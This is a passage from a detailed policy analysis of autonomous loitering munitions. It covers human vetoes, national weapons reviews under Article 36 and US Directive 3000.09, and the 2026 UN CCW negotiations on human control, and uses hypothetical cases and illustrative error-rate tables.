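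The last row has no supervisor, yet it has by far the smallest share of wrong strikes. The evacuated area has 2 civilian vehicles instead of 200, so the munition makes one hundredth as many false matches. To achieve the same reduction in Case C, a supervisor with a veto would have to stop 99 of every 100 wrong strikes, and none of the experiments suggests that hurried people can do this.

Strict limits on a weapon with no communications link can therefore give a commander more control in practice than a veto when the commander can keep the search away from civilians, the search is short enough for information about the area to stay valid, and tests have shown how the target profile fails in similar conditions. The commander can then study the area for hours before launch, with advisers and several sources of information, instead of judging one image in 18 seconds.

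Case A can meet these requirements if the search stays clear of shipping lanes. Case B can too, but a link to a supervisor would help if an armoured ambulance arrived or a tank crew surrendered. Limits set in advance cover only the dangers someone foresaw, and a supervisor may notice others. Bode and Watts therefore recommend limits on area and duration as well as direct human assessment of each target.

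In Case C the tanks are among the traffic, so the commander cannot move the search to an emptier area. A veto that leaves one strike in eight wrong would not make the attack acceptable. Requiring the operator to approve each strike might, if the operator had a clear picture, the munition had time to circle, and tests showed far better results than the invented 6%. But an operator who properly examined each vehicle would be choosing the individual target, so the munition would no longer be a search-area weapon.

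A weak veto can make matters worse if a commander accepts a larger search area or busier roads because "someone is watching". The supervisor may then be blamed for a strike they had little chance to stop, as nearly happened to the Patriot director.

In Case D, the anti-personnel munition over a town, it is doubtful that even requiring the supervisor's approval would protect people. The supervisor would have to use a small camera, perhaps in poor light, to tell soldiers from residents and notice anyone who was wounded or surrendering. The Australian cadets often mistook a camera for a weapon even though they had a clear picture and only one person to watch.

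## How do national weapons reviews assess these weapons?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In Case B, the commander who sends a munition over the evacuated front line relies on such a review, done months or years earlier. The defence ministry should have checked whether the munition can tell a tank from a tractor and whether the law allows its use at all.

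### What Article 36 requires

States that have joined the Protocol must review the weapons they buy as well as those they develop, so a member state that imports a loitering munition must review it even if the exporting state already has. Among the Harpy's buyers, China and South Korea are parties to the Protocol, but India and Turkey are not. The ICRC considers reviews critical for every armed force, whether or not its state is a party. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to conduct them.

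Because Article 36 mentions "study" and "development", the duty to review a weapon begins well before it enters regular service. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, so each should review a drone that picks its own targets before trying it in combat, even if it calls the mission a test.

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, because "some or all circumstances", taken literally, would cover every weapon, since a soldier can use any rifle to shoot a civilian. The state may not adopt a weapon whose normal or expected use would always be unlawful. If that use would be unlawful only in some settings, such as towns, the state may adopt the weapon but must keep it out of those settings. Even when a weapon passes without restrictions, the forces using it must comply with the targeting rules in every attack.

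The armed force largely defines a weapon's expected use. Manufacturers advertise most of the munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue for use in populated areas, but a government could buy one and declare that its forces will use it only on open front lines. The reviewer can then assess only that use. This is reasonable if orders and training hold soldiers to it, but otherwise the declaration makes the review easier to pass without making anyone safer.

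### A review of the munition in Case B

Suppose a state that has joined the main weapons treaties wants to buy the anti-tank munition in Case B, which uses a learned classifier to recognise vehicles. All the test figures below are invented.

The reviewer first establishes what the state is buying. A description of the gun and its ammunition may be enough for a rifle, but for this munition the reviewer also needs the software version, because the same airframe may strike different objects when it runs different software. The reviewer also needs the score at which the munition strikes and the armed force's plan for using it.

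Reviewers next check for specific bans. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines does not cover the munition, because the munition searches for vehicles and a person does not set it off. The Convention on Cluster Munitions would matter if the munition released several smaller charges. The ICRC explains that such a weapon is exempt only if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which detects and attacks a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. A version with a dozen charges would therefore be unlawful for this state, though not for the United States, which has not joined the convention. The munition in Case B has a single warhead, so it passes this step.

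Under the general rules that apply to every weapon, a weapon must not cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. An ordinary armour-piercing warhead raises no special problem under this rule. A weapon also must not be indiscriminate by nature, so the reviewer has to decide whether people can direct the munition at military objectives in its expected use.

The ICRC argues that reviewers can answer this only if an autonomous weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable. A list of radar frequencies meets all three conditions. With a neural network, tests may let a reviewer predict how often it will misclassify lorries as tanks, even if no one can explain why it misclassified a particular lorry. Prediction matters more for the legal question, which concerns what the weapon will strike. An explanation still helps the reviewer judge whether the prediction will hold in places where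 nobody has tested the munition.

The manufacturer reports a false-match rate of 2.2% from tests on 1,000 civilian vehicles. The reviewer asks for the results separately for each setting:

| Test setting | Civilian vehicles tested | False matches | False-match rate | Wrong share with 2 civilian vehicles in the box | Wrong share with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer farmland | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 12% |
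| Villages | 300 | 12 | 4% | 1.1% | 53% |
| Snow | 100 | 7 | 7% | 1.9% | 66% |

The last two columns show the share of the munition's matches that would be wrong if the box held 8 tanks and the munition recognised 90% of those it passed. The average of 2.2% does not match the figure for any of the three settings, and it would have been higher if the manufacturer had done a larger share of its testing in snow.

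Even the best result, three false matches in 600 tests, is an observed rate of 0.5% but is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. That calculation assumes 600 independently chosen vehicles, so 600 photographs of the same 30 tractors would be much weaker evidence. The reviewer should also find out whether the armed force ran its own tests and whether anyone tested the weapon against decoys or camouflage.

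A low overall error rate can hide frequent errors on a rare type of vehicle. Suppose the profile also accepts armoured troop carriers, and in a separate test it accepts nine out of ten ambulances built on the same chassis. Ambulances are so rare that these errors would hardly change the overall rate, but they are among the protected vehicles most likely to be at an evacuated front. The reviewer could insist that engineers remove troop carriers from the profile, but the munition would then not attack some lawful targets.

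The reviewer might approve the munition under these conditions:

- The search area is farmland without snow.
- The profile accepts tanks but not troop carriers.
- Civilians have left, and recent surveillance confirms it.
- The search lasts no more than an hour.
- Nobody changes the software or its strike threshold without a further review.

The first two conditions come from the tests, while the time limit depends on how quickly civilians could return. Engineers can enforce some conditions by making the planning software reject a two-hour search or an area outside the approved region. But the software cannot detect that a family has come back to its farm, so the commander needs to know about that condition and check it.

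### When does a change require a new review?

According to the ICRC, a state must conduct a new review if a modification alters a weapon's function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, this includes software changes that affect how it selects or attacks targets.

| Change | Why it matters | New review? |
|---|---|---|
| New paint on the casing | It does not affect what the munition strikes | No |
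| A battery that doubles the flight time | The search may outlast the commander's information | Yes, if users may search for longer |
| A lower strike threshold | The munition finds more tanks but also makes more false matches | Yes |
| A classifier retrained on new images | The result may change for any vehicle | Yes |
| Rocket launchers added to the profile | Some launchers look like lorries | Yes |
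| The same munition sent to a snowy region | The approval does not cover snow | Yes, before use there |

An update can make a weapon more dangerous yet look like a success in a report that gives only the number of targets found. Suppose enemy camouflage has cut the detection rate for tanks in summer farmland to 45%. Engineers retrain the classifier, which raises the detection rate to 85% but also raises the false-match rate from 0.5% to 2%. With two civilian vehicles in the search area, the share of matches that are wrong rises from about 0.3% to 0.6%. With 200, it rises from 22% to 37%.

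Retraining can also bring back an error that engineers had fixed, because it adjusts many weights at once. The safest response is to repeat the full set of tests after each update. When an engineer adds one frequency band to a rule-based profile, they can often work out what the change does by reading the list.

In a war this may be too slow. If the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, a review that takes six months would always assess outdated software. A reviewer could instead approve a fixed set of tests and limits in advance, then let a lawyer and an engineer clear each update within days if it stays inside those limits. Each clearance would still be a new review. The test images would have to stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise tune the classifier to them.

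No procedure of this kind works for a munition that keeps learning in flight, so the state would have to freeze the software before launch.

### Part of the targeting decision moves into the review

With a rifle, the reviewer assesses the gun and its ammunition, and the soldier decides whom to shoot. With a search-area weapon, the people who approve the target profile and its strike threshold make part of the targeting decision in advance.

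Yet the reviewer cannot complete the targeting decision. In summer farmland, the munition in the table would be wrong in 0.1% or 12% of its matches, depending on traffic that the reviewer will never see. The commander can find out about the traffic but may not know how the munition performed in tests. If the commander is told only that the munition was approved, nobody has combined the test results with the traffic information.

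The test results for each setting therefore need to accompany the weapon, in a form a commander can use. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders, and an adviser could compare the planned mission with the conditions of the approval. An approval from two years earlier cannot replace the commander's duty to verify the targets.

Reviewers of artillery also have to predict how it will be used, since they can't know which town a gun will shell. How widely shells scatter depends mostly on the gun, the range and the weather, but how often a search-area weapon hits the wrong target also depends on the traffic around its targets. A commander therefore learns very little from an unconditional approval of such a weapon.

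### How the United States reviews autonomous weapons

Because the United States has not joined the Protocol, its reviews rest on national policy. Military lawyers assess each weapon under a Department of Defense directive on the law of war. Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials under *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. These officials can refuse a weapon that the lawyers consider lawful.

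The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The munition in Case B is therefore autonomous if its user sends it to find any tank in the box. It could be semi-autonomous if the armed force intended it only for attacks on a column the operator had already selected.

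In the United States, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering decide together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They examine whether the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a flexible standard, and whether the weapon can finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. They also consider risks to people and objects that are not targets, plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review.

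For the review before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The officials now need evidence rather than plans. For Case B, they would look for trained operators, realistic tests against an enemy who uses countermeasures, and a way to monitor changes in the surroundings or in how soldiers use the munition. Engineers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram the munition if it behaves in unintended ways, and lawyers must have finished their full review.

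The directive does not set a maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, rather than to the lowest level possible. Officials must therefore decide how many unintended attacks they would accept.

Four types of weapon do not need the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode.
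2. Supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles.
3. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The directive also excludes mines. None of the exemptions covers a munition that searches for targets on its own, so all four cases would require senior approval, including Case D, the anti-personnel munition over a town, which the directive does not ban outright.

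The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the easiest to apply too broadly because it depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon. Software that could select a target on its own might enter service without senior review if the Pentagon intended operators to pick every target. The directive partly addresses this by requiring officials to record why a weapon is exempt and by forbidding commanders to use it outside the exemption without approval, but both safeguards depend on the Pentagon to enforce its own rules.

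The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. As the directive is worded, the waiver does not cover the separate, required legal review, so a lawyer would still have to assess a rushed munition, though possibly with fewer test results.

A variant of an approved weapon needs two new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much from the original's that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule would apply to most of the changes in the table for Case B, but only when the difference is "substantial". An armed force in a hurry has a reason to call a difference small. It can ask the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons for advice, but the directive does not require it to.

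Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought that the 2023 version made a vague process clear enough for officials to follow, without adding major new limits on development. Because an armed force now knows which approvals an autonomous weapon needs, the clearer process could make such weapons easier to acquire as well as safer.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. The update had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and no revised text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but the 2023 directive remains the latest published version.

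NSPM-11 also requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before. Regular revision could help it keep up with new software, but could also create uncertainty for long programmes, because a munition approved for development under one version might face different rules before it is fielded.

The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If the new directive applied that definition to each flight, a munition without a radio link would not meet it. The Pentagon could avoid this result by counting corrections made between flights, but those corrections would not stop a munition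 already in the air.

Critics worry mainly about the loss of testing. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident in an allied country, which might then restrict American access to its bases. He asked how the new directive would prevent this and whether the Pentagon office in charge of autonomous warfare had staff dedicated to the issue of civilian harm.

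In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write parts of the review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and keep records of their target selection data and logic. A Harpy without a data link would have difficulty meeting the supervision requirement, regardless of its timer. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

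Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by October 2027. The command's approved mission is to help build uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, so reviewers may have more weapons to assess in less time, whatever the revised directive requires.

### Britain, Australia and other countries

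Britain is a party to the Protocol. According to a booklet its Ministry of Defence published in 2016, military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre review a weapon at different stages of procurement. They check it against specific treaty bans and the general rules on injury, indiscriminate effects and the environment. They also consider how the law may develop, since a weapon bought today could remain in service for decades.

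Australia described its reviews in papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2019. It treats the legal review as one part of a "system of control" that also includes design, testing, training, rules of engagement and an evaluation after use. This suits search-area weapons better than a single verdict before purchase, because people at later stages can consider facts about the mission that a reviewer does not have. It works only if information passes between the stages, since a commander who never sees the test results cannot resolve the questions the review left open.

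Some countries use committees to review weapons. Sweden has a standing delegation that includes medical and technical experts as well as lawyers and officers. Norway also relies on a committee, under a directive its defence ministry issued in 2003. A mixed group is more likely than a lawyer working alone to notice that a false-match rate comes from unsuitable tests. Israel, which developed the Harpy, is not bound by Article 36 but says its military lawyers review new weapons as a matter of policy.

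The other governments' published accounts describe legal reviews that cover autonomous weapons along with all other weapons. The American system differs mainly in treating search-area weapons as a special risk and requiring named senior officials to approve them separately. But those officials are responsible for military policy and procurement, so they are not independent of the armed forces that want the weapons.

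None of these governments is known to have published a full review of a loitering munition that selects its own targets. The US Army has published reviews of simpler weapons, including a 1997 assessment of a combat shotgun. The Army could discuss wounds and ammunition openly in that review because an enemy gains little from knowing how a shotgun works. A comparable review of the Harpy would need to disclose which radars the weapon attacks and how reliably it recognises them.

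### Secret reviews and the lack of an outside check

Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, but only a small minority are publicly known to have a regular review procedure. Others may conduct reviews without announcing them. A small state that imports a few munitions may have no engineer who can test a classifier, and may have to rely on the seller's figures. Article 36 gives that state the same duty to review weapons as a major military power, but no right to see the manufacturer's data. The state would need to secure that right in the purchase contract.

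Even in the United States, outsiders cannot tell how the senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. This may mean that every American weapon qualified for an exemption, that nobody had proposed one that needed review, or that officials kept the results secret. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

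Governments have a good reason to keep some of this information secret. If Russia learned which vehicles a Ukrainian munition failed to recognise, it could copy their camouflage. An enemy that knew which radar bands a munition searches for could avoid those frequencies or set up a decoy that transmits on them. Article 36 also does not require states to publish their findings.

That reason does not justify complete silence. A government could, without giving away the profile, publish its method, how many weapons it reviewed, how many it refused or restricted, what kinds of civilian vehicle it included in tests, and whether an approval excludes populated areas. Human Rights Watch argues that such openness builds trust and makes monitoring possible. It also wants the Pentagon to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs a review.

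The lack of an outside check is harder to fix. Reviewers usually work for the defence ministry that wants the weapon, and no international body can examine their findings. Defenders of the system reply that insiders have the necessary clearances and technical knowledge, and that their advice can change a design before the state has spent much money on it. A parliamentary committee with access to secret documents could examine a sample of reviews without exposing them to an enemy. The incident repository in the Senate committee's draft would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so reviewers could compare their predictions with what happened in use.

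In a May 2026 Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani argue that the flexible American standard needs stronger safeguards, including minimum review protocols. Common protocols could settle technical questions, such as how many ambulances to include in a test or when to repeat the tests after an update, but not disagreements about the law. Two careful reviewers with identical test results could still disagree about Case C, where civilian traffic crosses the box, if one shared the ICRC's view of expected mistakes and the other shared Wood's. The ICRC supports strong reviews but argues that they cannot replace international limits, because states disagree about what the existing rules require.

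## What have the UN talks agreed about human control?

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2014. In September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed by consensus that such weapons need "control and human judgement". To reach that agreement, governments gave up several limits on targets, strikes and software in earlier drafts. In November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

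### From responsibility to limits

The CCW held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the Group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the Group adopted eleven guiding principles, affirming that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles use the loose term "human-machine interaction" for the human role in an attack, and its quality and extent should depend on the context and the weapon. This principle rules out very little, because entering a Harpy's frequency bands and launching it counts as interaction.

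The Group's 2023 report was more concrete, calling on states to limit, "when necessary", the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The user of a Harpy already sets most of these limits before launch. The report gave no figures for them and left each state to decide when a limit was necessary.

Later in 2023 the CCW's parties told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore end up in a treaty, in a political declaration or in neither. The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected them in a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures that states "should" take to ensure it:

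1. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethical considerations.
2. Ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. Ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
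4. Ensure that users can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
5. Limit the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects".

None of these measures requires a person to review each target. A commander could complete the human assessment in the first measure before launch. That assessment concerns legal obligations, especially the effects of the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A Harpy without a data link could satisfy the fourth measure by destroying itself when its search ends.

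The December text also contained outright prohibitions. For search-area weapons, the most important is a ban on using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate its effects and keep them within the limits that IHL sets for that attack. The rule depends on the circumstances, so it could allow a munition in Case B, over an evacuated front line, but ban the same munition in Case C, where civilian traffic crosses the search box.

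### Why a preset target profile does not exempt a weapon

Under the December text, a weapon still counted as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of its targets, so a government could not claim that its search-area weapon was exempt because a person had decided what it would look for. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that people always do part of the identification before launch, by choosing the criteria, building the target profile and deciding how close a match must be. If that exempted a weapon, the text would cover hardly any weapons.

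The report the Group adopted on 4 September 2026 keeps this approach. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the new characterisation in paragraph 25. This characterisation covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results while no operator intervenes. On a natural reading, this includes a munition whose supervisor has a veto but does not use it.

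Under paragraph 25, a weapon remains covered if people determine only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they have chosen a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, which is machine-made like the others from these talks, the Chair explained just before adoption that this phrase means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets within which the weapon decides what to strike does not qualify.

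The word "specific" was added late. Nigeria supported the addition, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. Without that word, a commander could have called every enemy tank in a district a "group of targets".

All four cases therefore fall within the characterisation when the munition searches alone. A sensor-fused munition released over an identified column of tanks probably falls outside it. The Group's position on that weapon was closer to CNAS's than to the ICRC's, and nearly the same as that of the American directive, which treats weapons aimed at "specific target groups" as semi-autonomous. An ambulance in the column would depend on the ordinary targeting rules for protection.

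The Chair also recorded that the characterisation depends on what a system can do rather than its intended purpose. The Group considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. For example, IAI sells the Mini Harpy with a choice of operator control or full autonomy, so a government could not take it outside the characterisation by promising to use only operator control. Under the American directive, by contrast, the intended use can exempt a weapon from senior review.

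Sari warns that the characterisation may now be too broad. The December text covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text instead says "operating together", which the Chair considers equivalent. Sari doubts this, because a modern network may pass data about a target through different sensors and computers on different days. Read literally, the new wording could make any of them part of an autonomous weapon, and possibly subject to a weapons review. The Group allowed for the characterisation to be revised later.

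### What changed between December and September

After a session in March, the Chair issued another version in June and a draft final report on 7 July. He proposed further changes on 31 August and circulated a revised draft on 3 September, according to the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Group adopted the final report the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the report by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

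The table follows the main clauses. Where it gives a date, the change appeared in the Chair's draft of that day.

| Subject | Text of December 2025 | Change by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Kept |
| Human assessment of legal obligations | Part of the first measure | Apparently kept, in a separate subparagraph (3 September) |
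| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Deleted |
| Types of target, duration and area | Limits help users control effects | Kept, but as things that users "can" limit (1 September) |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits | Deleted (1 September) |
| Defined perimeter | Required by the fifth measure | Deleted (July) |
| Restriction to military objects | Required by the fifth measure | Deleted (July) |
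| Changes to mission parameters | None that are significant without human intervention | Kept, with prior human authorisation allowed (1 September) |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Added by July, then deleted |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Deleted (3 September) |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", within their own obligations |

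The word "can" weakened the clause on limiting targets, duration and area. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that, in the debate of 1 September, the ICRC pointed out that the clause required users to be able to limit these things, not necessarily to do so. Under that wording, a commander who could have limited the search to one hour but chose nine would comply. Two days later the Chair described what was apparently the same clause as being "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report", so after three years of drafting the limits were not much stronger than when the Group began.

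Governments disagreed about whether the text should mention the number of engagements. The Chair had deleted the phrase because the broader term "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted to restore it. Norway argued that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of strikes is a practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. Such a limit would not affect a single Harpy, which can strike only once, but it would matter for a reusable drone that could attack several targets in turn.

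The restriction to "military objects" was ambiguous from the start. The ICRC reads it as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but Additional Protocol I does not define "military object", and a state could have applied the term to a bus carrying soldiers. The clause more clearly excluded people as targets, because soldiers are not objects. It was therefore the only one of the five measures that counted against sending an anti-personnel munition over a town, as in Case D. The defined perimeter was dropped along with the clause, though "geographical scope" still gave the text some limit on area.

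In August the ICRC proposed two replacements. One would restrict these weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and the other would prohibit any autonomous weapon that people trigger or whose target profile represents people. The Chair's 3 September list of changes included neither.

The December text did not mention predictability, though it required users to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects. By July the draft required the weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate on 2 September, Ukraine called this "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user wants a reliable weapon. Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before the terms, arguing that the weapon should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and comply with IHL. Britain objected that the terms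 had no distinct legal meaning. It explained that engineers use "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an output, not that investigators can trace a strike to a responsible person.

The final text dropped all four terms. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair, in presenting the text, described a requirement that people can understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances. For a learned target profile, error rates for each setting might meet that requirement even if no engineer could explain a particular mistake. The text still bans effects that users cannot anticipate, and nobody can anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon, so dropping the terms weakens the text less than it first appears to. But reviewers no longer have a clear list of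 properties to test.

The Chair dropped the clause on manufacture and transfer from the revised draft. When he presented the draft, he explained that some delegations had rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might have weakened obligations states already have, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the clause's removal. Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk that transferred weapons end up in the wrong hands.

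Governments also changed which law the weapons must comply with. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text narrowed this from all international law to IHL alone. The Chair described it as "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the United States had proposed and Norway understood to include human rights law wherever that applies in war. The Chair's broader description is probably closer to the text, because he presented the new wording as language from the CCW's preamble.

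### Is one judgement before launch enough?

The hardest negotiations were over the sentence that introduces control. On 1 September the Chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". This would change the meaning, because "human" applies to both nouns in the old phrase but clearly applies only to "judgement" in the new one.

Israel supported the change. It argued that the old phrase encouraged readers to assume continuous human control over the weapon, whereas people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and activation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. This concern had some basis, as Finland argued that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack after a human no longer could.

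To reassure the critics, the Chair added that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. Norway and Pakistan thought this still allowed too much, because a commander could satisfy the whole paragraph by making that determination in good faith before launch, even with no means of constraining the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed out that the duty of constant care may require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Israel objected that the same words required too much. It argued that IHL does not require a human determination for each use and that the paragraph should require only a lawful result.

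Ireland proposed a stricter version, in which people must also be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack.

Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not demand constant control. On Norway's reading, if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the duty to cancel an attack requires armed forces to keep a way to recall the weapon. If it does, a munition without a data link fails the test when the refugee column approaches the search box in Case C.

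The ICRC's position offers a compromise between the two sides. It told the Group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to have direct control over the weapon itself. That could allow the use of a munition with no link to an operator over an evacuated front line, but rarely over busy roads.

The Chair said that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, but he did not mention a requirement for a data link. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase. Supporters of stricter rules had already largely conceded that point, since Norway, Pakistan and Ireland all accepted that control need not be constant.

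### What governments want, and why

The United States changed its position on the word "control" during 2026. According to the Lieber Institute, its delegates rejected the term "human control" in March. By September, as Pakistan recalled in the debate, they were proposing that people give effect to their judgement through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before a weapon is used. The United States could accept control as long as a commander could finish exercising it before launch.

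The American reasons did not change. The United States argues that existing law requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that no fixed threshold suits every weapon. It also argues that a fixed standard would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who do not follow it. That is a good reason not to accept limits unilaterally, but a weaker reason to reject a treaty that binds both sides. The disadvantage would return if the other side cheated, which would be hard to detect when a weapon's mode is a software setting.

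Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that human control is important but each state should decide what form it takes. A standard that each state defines for itself could hardly restrain anyone. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antennas, but under that standard Moscow could still count programming their route as human control.

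Israel wanted the measures presented as practical tools that states "can" use "where appropriate". It also wanted to let a weapon change its mission parameters without human authorisation unless the change would violate IHL. It argued that lawful updates may take place within limits that people set beforehand. But someone or something must still judge whether a change is lawful, and after activation only the software could do so.

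China called human control the core of the provision and preferred the original phrase, "human judgement and control". But it wanted to delete the limits on scale, duration and area and keep only the types of target, because it thought armed forces could meet the requirement of distinction in different ways in different battles. It also feared that the clause on mission parameters would lead to constant human control. Under China's version, the user of an anti-tank munition would have to specify tanks but not where or for how long to search. Cases B and C would then look the same, since they differ only in area.

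Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the report as a technical reference but not as a step towards a treaty. It stated for the record that "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has, and that the references to control create no new legal standard. To protect its industry, it also stated that nothing in the report requires companies to share source code or training data.

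India has also resisted a treaty. In 2023 it voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and argued that the subject belonged in the CCW.

The states that want a treaty argue that general principles leave too much to each government. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Panama stressed that without human control, it would be hard to determine who is responsible for a war crime. These states were willing to start with an imperfect draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready to negotiate from the draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later.

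The ICRC similarly considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but thought a finished treaty would need the two additions on people and military objectives by nature. It also rejected the claim that the listed measures were too rigid, arguing that they set no maximum area or time and that armed forces already follow them with existing weapons. This is a fair reply to the objection that no single threshold suits every weapon, because the draft contained no numerical threshold.

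### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October the Group's supporters tried to turn its report into a mandate to negotiate. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed finishing a draft protocol, the CCW's form of treaty, within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

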